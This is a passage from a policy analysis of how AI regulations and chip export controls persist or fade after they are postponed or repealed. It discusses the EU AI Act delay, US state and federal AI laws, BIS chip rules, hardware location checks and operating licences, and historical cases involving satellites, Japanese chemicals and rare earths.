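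Notified bodies, the organisations that certify products in the EU, have less at stake than the size of the Act suggests, because makers of most systems in the first group check their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers must use a notified body if no official standard exists. If the standards arrive before the new date, these makers can follow them and check themselves, so the postponement could permanently reduce demand for outside certification. Notified bodies already do other safety checks on medical devices and other products in the second group, and that work can support them while they wait.

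Like the one-year suspension of the American export restrictions, the postponement has a fixed end date, but companies may doubt that the EU will keep to it. The company in the earlier model loses $0.3 million a year by running a system that would cost $2 million to rebuild. Running it through the sixteen-month delay costs $0.4 million. Mothballing it costs about $0.07 million in upkeep, plus $1 million to restart if the duties apply. Ignoring interest, the company should keep the system running if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the duties will apply in December 2027. A company that has built nothing should wait. A postponement therefore tends to preserve existing systems and stop new ones, and a survey of the whole industry would mix the two effects.

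The Act's duties do not apply to high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the starting date, unless the makers later change the design significantly. Systems sold to private buyers during the sixteen-month delay will therefore stay exempt after December 2027. If legislators moved the starting date earlier again, they could not easily cover those systems without also changing this exemption.

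### Why a system can outlive the rule it was built for

A company that sells in several places usually builds one compliance system for all of them, because running separate versions costs more. Adding a jurisdiction then costs little, and repealing one law saves little. If a system covering California, New York and the EU costs $0.6 million a year, the company will keep nearly all of it when New York repeals its law. It saves much only when the strictest remaining rule or the last one is repealed. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's version of this, in which companies apply European rules to their products worldwide.

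Another jurisdiction's law can sustain a system only if it covers the same companies and asks for similar work.

| Rule | Main companies covered | Work it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, serious incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
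| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Makers of such models, with more duties for the most powerful | Technical documents, risk tests, serious incident reports | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in hiring, credit, medical devices and similar areas | Risk management, logs, human oversight, conformity checks | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
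| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies that use AI in important decisions, and their suppliers | Disclosure and record-keeping | Due to apply from January 2027 |

A frontier developer whose federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 now has to prepare for three other laws on severe risks. It still needs people to test models, write safety documents and report incidents, even without a federal requirement. These laws do not restore federal reporting. Under SB 53, the company publishes its framework and sends incident reports to a California emergency agency, but no federal office receives its training plans.

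The companies targeted by Colorado's law have weaker outside reasons to keep their compliance systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover discrimination in hiring or lending, and the EU's rules on those uses will not apply for another year. Until then, existing discrimination law is a company's main outside reason to keep testing for bias. In a federal case against the software company Workday, for example, job applicants over 40 allege that its screening tools rejected them because of their age, and in 2025 the judge let them seek others to join the suit. Discrimination law penalizes discriminatory results but does not require a particular compliance system, so companies can respond by testing more, using AI less or keeping fewer records.

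Lawsuits also differ from regulations in timing, because a court may decide in 2029 whether a company was careful in 2026. By then it is too late to run the tests the company skipped. This gives companies a reason to keep testing even where no regulator requires it, but only if they are large enough to be worth suing or to care about their reputation with insurers.

States are still adding rules. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA asked for a veto. Each new law gives companies another reason to keep a compliance system they built for an older law, but it may also require different definitions and forms. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December debate that such differences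 burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What a federal override would change

A federal override of state AI laws could remove their support for compliance systems in many states at once. The effect would depend on what Congress put in their place. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without requiring anything of developers instead. Frontier developers would then have had only the EU's rules, the risk of lawsuits and their own policies as reasons to maintain their compliance systems.

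Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, following their June draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described. The Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the June draft also included safety plans and licensed audits, and California does not require audits. If the final law keeps such duties, developers would use their existing documents and staff to comply with a new authority, and the audit market would grow.

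The bill would leave in place general state law, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. Most of Colorado's replacement law would therefore survive, since it mainly covers companies that use AI in decisions. Its requirements for those companies' suppliers might not survive.

In November Trahan proposed changing the override of state laws into a floor, so that the federal law would displace only less protective state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. A floor would mostly preserve the ability of one jurisdiction's rules to substitute for another's, since a state could still sustain a demanding system after a federal repeal. The word "protective" is a weak point, because a state law might require faster but less detailed incident reports, and a court would have to decide which law protects people better.

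A time limit would affect companies as a postponement does. Under a three-year override, a company that expects state duties to return has reason to keep the parts of its system that federal law does not require. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote Utah's failed bill, objects that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", because states could not respond to new risks in that time.

Federal pressure has already had some effect without an override. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department challenged the original AI law in court, and legislators replaced it before any judge ruled. Legislators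 had already postponed that law in August 2025, months before Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the lawsuits were not the only cause of its replacement.

This kind of pressure prevents new regulatory systems more easily than it removes old ones. Developers in Utah did not yet have a state duty, and companies in Colorado had not begun to comply with that state's law. By contrast, California's SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, and companies have published documents under it.

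Congress is unlikely to settle the matter in 2026. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and took full control of six more state governments, which Lau and colleagues expect may act faster than Congress. For a company deciding whether to keep a system, these results make it more likely that a rule will return or that another state will adopt one. Even a complete federal override would leave the EU's duties for general-purpose models in place, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe would still need staff to meet them.

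## How compute controls are withdrawn, in law and in hardware

American controls on AI chips change faster than most of the laws described so far, because one office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can rewrite them without a vote or a public consultation. It has tightened or loosened them at least eight times since October 2022. None of the loosenings restored the earlier rules, although the bureau can do so. In September 2025, for example, it rescinded a Biden-era rule on exports of civilian firearms and returned to the rules of Trump's first term, according to its *News and Updates* (2026).

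### The layers of a compute control

A compute control usually combines several measures. Performance thresholds determine which chips need a licence, and licence policy determines which sales officials approve. Limits on remote access cover companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Reporting duties show officials where chips go and who uses them. Some members of Congress also want checks built into the chips.

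| Layer | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence policy | The bureau, often on the president's instructions | Days or weeks | Buyer screening, test laboratories, penalties for past sales |
| Performance thresholds | The bureau | Days or weeks | Chips that companies designed to fit under the limit |
| Limits on remote access | The bureau, or a court that finds it exceeded its powers | Weeks for the bureau, possibly years for a court | Customer records and ownership checks |
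| Reporting duties | Whoever imposed them: an agency, the president or Congress | At once, for future reports | Information that officials already hold |
| Mechanisms inside chips | The manufacturer and whoever holds the keys | Weeks for software, years for circuits | The circuits, and buyers' suspicion of them |

Loosening a licence policy does not cancel penalties for earlier sales. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal shipments to a Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The settlement also requires several audits of its export compliance programme, which a looser licence policy would not end. Exporters must also keep records of their transactions for five years.

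Thresholds influence what companies design. After the bureau tightened its limits in 2023, Nvidia created the H20 for the Chinese market. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the chip had much less processing power than Nvidia's best products but strong memory, which made it better at running AI models than at training them. Raising a threshold later would not recover the cost of designing such a chip.

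A government that ends a reporting requirement keeps what it has learned, including how to run the system. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Biden's revoked order on AI showed that officials could administer compute-based reporting, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead officials.

### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

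On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment that makes them. It rewrote the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original test for chips relied partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia had reduced that speed to keep selling in China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the replacement, performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its size. The bureau also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through third parties, and required exporters to notify it before selling some weaker chips.

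The 2023 revision introduced TPP as the regulations' measure of a chip's processing power. The Diffusion Rule, the H200 rule and the data-centre rule of November 2026 all use it. TPP has outlasted a policy that relied on it, as has the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the strictest. Every other country received a quota of 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an agreement with Washington, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department dropped enforcement only two days before companies had to comply, so those that had prepared on time had already paid for their preparations.

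When the department stopped enforcing the rule, it left the older controls on China in place and issued new guidance the same day. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises the guidance. One document warned that companies using AI chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei risked violating American export law. Another told suppliers of advanced chips to treat it as a red flag if a data centre in any country trained AI models for a company based in China.

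The formal rescission in November 2026 was also incomplete. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and a scheme for approving data centres in advance. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it kept a licence exemption for certain shipments connected with chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. American jurisdiction over advanced chips is therefore wider than it was before January 2025, although the bureau says it never enforced the rule that widened it.

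### The H20 letters

The government never published a regulation for the H20. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and five days later that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, after selling $4.6 billion of the chips.

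In July, about three months after the government imposed an indefinite licence requirement on the H20, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The requirement itself remained, so the H20 did not return to its position before April. Rhodium Group pointed out that, because no regulation backed the letters imposing the requirement, officials could either drop it or approve more or fewer sales as a bargaining tool with Beijing.

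Rhodium Group distinguishes controls meant to hold back China's chip industry from controls meant to extract concessions. It puts the restrictions on chip design software in the second group, and the government lifted those on 2 July 2025, as S&P Global reported. The controls on manufacturing equipment belong in the first group, and the bureau tightened them in August 2025 by ending an arrangement that had let some foreign chipmakers equip their Chinese factories without individual licences. The bureau said it would let the chipmakers keep those factories running but not expand or upgrade them.

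A control's purpose therefore helps predict how long it will last, but officials sometimes disagree about that purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the H20 reversal was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

### The conditions on the H200

The H200 policy that Trump announced on 8 December 2025 took effect on 15 January 2026. It made sales to Chinese companies possible, but with conditions that had not existed when they could buy such chips freely.

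- *Performance.* Besides the TPP ceiling, a chip must exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- *Volume.* An exporter can send China and Macau no more than half the processing power it has shipped to American customers in the form of the same product. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could export 500,000.
- *Supply.* The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
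- *Testing.* The laboratory that samples each shipment must do its tests on American soil and have no financial stake in the deal.
- *Buyer checks.* The exporter must describe the buyer's security and customer screening, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries.

The volume cap could tighten without any decision by the bureau. As American customers move to newer chips, domestic sales of the H200 will slow and the export allowance will stop growing. The bureau can also use the testing condition to halt sales without rewriting the regulation. It may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

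Trump had also said that the government would receive 25% of the revenue. He imposed that charge separately from the export rule, through a January 2026 proclamation that put a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff applies to the H200 because the chip is made in Taiwan and has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. A government that wanted to restore the earlier terms of trade would have to withdraw both the licensing rule and the tariff.

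The bureau kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. It can judge a Shenzhen company's application on the facts, but the company's subsidiary in Singapore should expect a refusal.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap between buying chips and renting them. It requires a licence from exporters who know their chips will go to a data centre above the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese and other embargoed customers. Data centres that pool their computing power count together towards the limit. The licence requirement also applies after delivery, so chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until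 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them.

If a foreign data centre will not supply enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Exporters must therefore collect records of who owns those customers, and the records would remain if the bureau withdrew the rule.

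Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports monthly. In July 2026 the bureau let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, but in November it required licences for everyone in the country except recipients it had approved in advance.

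By one measure, the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule it rescinded. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the older rule let companies export more than twice 12 million TPP (total processing performance) as a low-volume order without a licence.

Parts of this system come from two earlier decisions to loosen controls. When the department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it told suppliers to watch for data centres that trained models for Chinese companies. When it allowed H200 sales, it made exporters list remote users. In November the bureau made that kind of scrutiny a licence requirement. It also tightened a Biden-era scheme that makes chip factories presume a powerful chip is restricted unless an approved or authorised company designed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a deadline in the scheme in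 April, and the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

The remote-access limits may nevertheless be the easiest part to overturn, because the bureau's authority over them is uncertain. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this power explicitly, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether current law supports the whole rule. A legal challenge would be difficult, because the 2018 export control act also exempts such rules from ordinary judicial review procedures. Challengers would probably have to argue that the bureau had exceeded its authority under the statute.

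The rule also gives companies a reason to distrust future loosening. Its introduction states that an older control on sales "for" Chinese entities has always covered chips that a Chinese company mostly uses remotely. The bureau advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. A company that has seen officials reinterpret a rule may keep screening customers after the next loosening, in case officials later decide it covered less than it seemed to.

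### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip has left the country, officials often cannot tell whether the approved buyer still has it. Location verification checks where a chip is after its sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to track them and to notify the government if they suspect that a chip has reached a prohibited user. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations, and signals that a chip answers.

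Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the export records. Ansari classes inspections as ready for use because they need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously. In attestation, a company declares in writing where its chips are. This costs little, and its reliability depends on the company's honesty and fear of penalties. Neither method changes the chip, so if a government stops using them, only the paperwork remains.

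The third method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. No Chinese city is that close to Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip cannot seem nearer as long as the key never leaves it.

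Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, or under $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. Ansari thinks the software version is feasible in the near term, but that a version built into circuits with strong protection against tampering needs further research. The software version would be easier to reverse, because a manufacturer can remove it with an update.

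The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them but had never put this in writing.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill. One of those proposals, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules. The tracking method could still change before a vote. Rhodium Group saw amendments in 2025 moving the bill towards physical audits, which Trump's AI adviser David Sacks favoured. If Congress passes the bill, the Commerce Department could not drop the tracking duty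 by itself. The Remote Access Security Act would instead give the department a power it could stop using.

Nvidia has adopted a version of tracking on its own. In December 2025 it introduced location checks as an optional software update, according to XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia’s Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, and share location data for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer.

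No law requires these measures, so Nvidia can end them at any time. It has not said what happens to customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also reportedly told foreign cloud companies during the summer that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, it gave the instruction orally and applied it only to new contracts. The public might never know if Nvidia dropped this condition.

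### Chips that need permission to run

Fleet Intelligence shows where a chip is, but other designs would let someone disable a chip. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced AI chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

Ansari reviews several designs that could enforce such a licence. In one, by the researcher James Petrie, engineers would scatter thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit would have an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and a new licence, signed with a secret key, would top it up. If the allowance reached zero, the circuit would disrupt the part of the chip it controls and the chip would fail. Ten thousand circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, describe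 a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop these mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. By that estimate, if Congress required them at the start of 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

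If a location check wrongly places a chip in a forbidden country, officials investigate and correct the record, whereas an operating licence that fails to arrive stops a data centre and the services that depend on it. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many governments would refuse to give another country that power over their computers.

A system that reports on a chip can also become one that disables it. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Buyers considering a chip with location checks therefore have to think about what its maker or government might add later.

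### Undoing a hardware mechanism

A government can repeal a requirement for new chips in a day, but chips already in data centres keep the required circuits until their owners replace them. How long that takes depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose every chip in use has the circuits when the requirement ends, no later chip has them, and owners use each chip for five years.

| Time after repeal | Share of chips with the mechanism, if purchases stay level | Share if purchases double each year |
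|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 48% |
| 2 years | 60% | 23% |
| 3 years | 40% | 10% |

When chip purchases grow fast, chips with the mechanism become a smaller share of all chips sooner, but owners of older chips are still stuck with it. Those chips also stay in use longer, because more of them were new when the requirement ended. After three years, 77% of them would still be running, compared with 40% if purchases had stayed level.

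For those owners, the effect of repeal depends on who holds the keys that sign licences. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer writes a key for checking licences into the chip, and nobody can replace it later. A chip that needs a new licence every month would still need one after repeal. Whoever held the matching signing key would have to keep issuing licences or, if the design allowed it, issue one that never expires.

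If an agency that issued the licences chips need to keep running closed, lost its budget or lost the key it uses to issue them, every chip that depended on it would stop, whereas chips already abroad would keep running if the Bureau of Industry and Security closed tomorrow. Engineers could prevent this by making chips run normally when a licence lapses, but then withholding a licence would no longer stop anyone from using them. As a compromise, engineers could build in a date after which the chip runs without a licence, but a legislature could not then extend the control for chips already sold.

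Petrie and colleagues suggest dividing the power, so that a licence needs the approval of all or most of a group of governments. This protects buyers from a single hostile government, but it also prevents one government from undoing the system alone. Ansari considers control by several parties speculative, partly because nobody has settled what should happen when one of them does not respond.

The last difficulty is proving to a distrustful buyer that a mechanism has been removed. A seller can prove that a chip has a location check by showing it respond to a signal, but proving that it has no hidden one would mean examining billions of transistors and all the software that controls them, and a later update could change that software. Publishing the design of the security circuits would help, and Petrie and colleagues recommend it, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory followed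 the design. Buyers could also cut open a sample of chips, but they would learn little about the software. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule do not address this problem, because their purpose is to confirm to the American government that a chip is no more powerful than its exporter says.

Chinese authorities have long argued that monitoring features could let American agencies collect data, and that chips could contain hidden ways for outsiders to control them. Nobody has confirmed these claims. But Nvidia introduced its location check as optional software and made it compulsory for some customers within a year, so buyers have reason to doubt that an optional feature will stay optional. Removing the software would not end that doubt, because Nvidia could restore it with another update.

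## What happened when earlier export controls were lifted

The United States is still revising its controls on AI chips, so nobody can yet measure their lasting effects. But governments lifted or loosened controls on satellites, chipmaking chemicals, rare earth metals and encryption long enough ago to see whether buyers and sellers went back to trading as they had before.

### American satellites and their "ITAR-free" rivals

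For most of the time since 1976, the United States has classed commercial satellites as weapons and controlled their export under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's looser system. Around then, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and engineers from the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, joined the investigations. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had helped China improve its missiles (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). In 1998 Congress passed a law that returned satellites to ITAR in 1999.

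According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the rules applied to any foreign satellite with even one American component, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite that customers could launch on Chinese rockets. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American rules since the 1999 change.

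American companies' share of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. (The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%.) A 2007 US government study attributed the decline to the arms rules and estimated, from a survey of space companies, that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

Hoffner argues that the study misread the figures. The American share was already returning to its old level by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, while the arms rules were still in force. The industry also records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale, so many of the satellites counted in the 63% figure were ordered in the early 1990s, when the arms rules also applied. The American share fell after the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the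 American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. James Lewis (2008), in *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology*, adds that governments in Europe, Japan, China and India had decided to build up their own satellite industries anyway.

Hoffner concedes that the American share might have been even higher without the rules, but a loss that reversed while they were in force cannot be a lasting effect of them. The European substitute did not last either. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's satellites, had dropped the ITAR-free line by 2013. The State Department also found that the most profitable model had always contained American parts, because some American suppliers had shipped components without the necessary licence.

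The government returned export control of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department on 10 November 2014. Regulators reported a steep drop in enquiries and workload within months, according to Seradata's *Satellite 2015* (2015). But Congress kept the ban on sales to China, so the reform did not test whether the customers with the strongest reason to buy ITAR-free satellites would return to US suppliers.

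The arms rules' reputation outlasted the ITAR-free satellites. De Selding's *Has U.S. satellite export reform worked?*, written more than three years after the reform, reported that people at space conferences still jumped at the mention of ITAR. Foreign companies still advertise ITAR-free products, according to *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Their customers have some reason for caution, since the arms rules still cover some space hardware.

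The satellite controls may have done more to delay China than to stop it. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from this case that a determined rival eventually acquires the technology, and that a control works best while only a few places supply it. By this account, lifting a control after the technology has spread would change little, because the buyer needs the seller less.

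### Japanese chemicals and South Korean chips

Japan's controls on South Korea are a better test, because they had known start and end dates and covered specific products. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries a circuit's pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. Japan said that South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News media described the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. Japan restored normal treatment in March 2023, after 44 months, and Seoul withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export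 of 3 chip components to Korea* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared Japan's shipments of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and polyimide to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its exports to other countries. Hydrogen fluoride shipments fell by 96.8% in the first quarter under the controls and were still well below normal in 2021. Shipments of the other two chemicals showed no clear fall. The controls covered only some types of polyimide and only the photoresist for the most advanced chips, which made up less than 1% of its trade category by quantity. Japan eased licensing for some of that photoresist in December 2019.

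Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reports Korea International Trade Association figures for Japan's share of South Korean imports in the year the controls began and in their last full year.

| Chemical | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |

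Other counts give different levels, probably because they group the products differently, but hydrogen fluoride falls furthest in all of them.

Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports also failed to recover fully. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult* puts it above 40% in 2018, around 10% from 2020 to 2022, and above 20% in 2023, the year the controls ended. If Japan would have kept 40% without the controls, about two thirds of their effect remained that year, by the measure used for the Brazilian electricity programme. Imports from China were growing throughout the period, so Japan might have lost some share anyway. But import shares understate what Japanese producers lost, because they leave out the hydrogen fluoride that South Korean companies began to make for themselves.

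The South Korean company Solbrain, with funding from Samsung, finished a plant for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride early in 2020. Solbrain's sales roughly doubled in two years, to about 1 trillion won in 2022. SK Materials began mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride gas in mid-2020. By the time Japan lifted the controls, South Korean chipmakers could buy material of equal purity at home and had little reason to switch back, as Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023) had predicted. The Japanese producer Morita Chemical, which had sent more than 90% of its exports to South Korea, received no export permits for six months, and its yearly profit fell by 90%. After the controls ended, a Morita official said the company did not expect those exports to recover and wanted to sell more in other countries, such as the United States.

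South Korea found photoresist much harder to replace. Imports from Japan fell by about 10% in 2019 but passed their 2018 level in 2020 and reached $367 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily. ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, attributes the growth to a boom in chip production, which could have hidden some loss of business for Japanese suppliers. South Korea made none of the restricted type of photoresist before 2019, and its first mass producer, Dongjin Semichem, started only at the end of 2022. Even so, Japan's share seems to have kept falling after the controls ended. SemiMedia (2025), a trade news site, puts it at 93.2% in 2018 and 65.4% in 2024. Few photoresist shipments were at risk, so the decline looks more like a response to the threat of losing supply than to any shortage.

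Some of what looks like diversification is Japanese production in other countries. Imports of photoresist from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the first months of the controls, and Samsung was reportedly buying from a joint venture there between the Japanese company JSR and a Belgian research institute. Mizuho Bank thinks hydrogen fluoride makers could have kept more of their customers by exporting from plants abroad or building plants in South Korea. Mynavi News' *東京応化工業、韓国に半導体向け高純度化学薬品工場を新設 約120億円を投資* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese supplier, completed a 12 billion yen plant in South Korea for other high-purity chemicals. The company says it wants to be near its customers and shorten delivery times, which doesn't show how much the 2019 controls influenced its decision.

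South Korea still depends on foreign suppliers even though it makes its own hydrogen fluoride, because Solbrain and its competitors refine a raw material that they buy largely from China. In the spring of 2026, after war in the Gulf disrupted sulphur supplies and China restricted exports, the price of that material rose to as much as 130% above its level at the start of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*.

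### Rare earths and the mine that went bankrupt

Rare earths are seventeen metals used in magnets, lasers, catalysts and electronics. By the early 2010s China produced 97% of the world's supply, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014). In 2010 China cut its export quotas sharply, and during a territorial dispute that autumn it stopped shipments to Japan. The United States, Japan and the European Union challenged the quotas at the WTO and won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in 2015.

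By then the shortage was long over. Prices shot up in 2011 but soon returned to their earlier level, according to *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think*, from Human Progress, a newsletter that argues for free markets. Small Chinese miners kept exporting through neighbouring countries, and the authorities could not police them all. Magnet makers found ways to use less rare earth metal, and oil refineries switched to other catalysts for a time. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats the embargo on Japan as close to a best case for a sanction, but finds that such adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

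The same adjustments ruined the new suppliers. The American company Molycorp had spent heavily to reopen and expand the Mountain Pass mine in California, expecting prices to stay high. Its new processing plant began operating after prices had started to fall, and the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2015. Falling prices had hurt Molycorp before China removed the quotas, so it would probably have failed even if the quotas had stayed. In late 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* still put China's share of supply above 90%.

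Lynas, an Australian mining company, survived the same fall in prices. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz had agreed to provide $250 million in return for a long-term supply of its metals, and they later eased the repayment terms when Lynas struggled. Molycorp had no lender with a similar interest in keeping its mine open.

The controls may have had a more lasting effect on the industries that use the metals. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* studied the 2010 restrictions and found that cutting foreign manufacturers off from such an input can push them to innovate, sometimes enough to leave them stronger than before. Counting mines would miss this effect, because manufacturers can keep a better magnet design at no cost after the metal becomes cheap again, even while mines lose money.

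A new owner restarted the Mountain Pass mine a few years after the bankruptcy. In April 2025, China imposed new export controls on several rare earths (CNA, *Intersections Issue 15*, 2025). In terms of the model of compliance systems, the rule came back after ten years, and most buyers had by then given up their protection against it.

### Weak encryption that nobody removed

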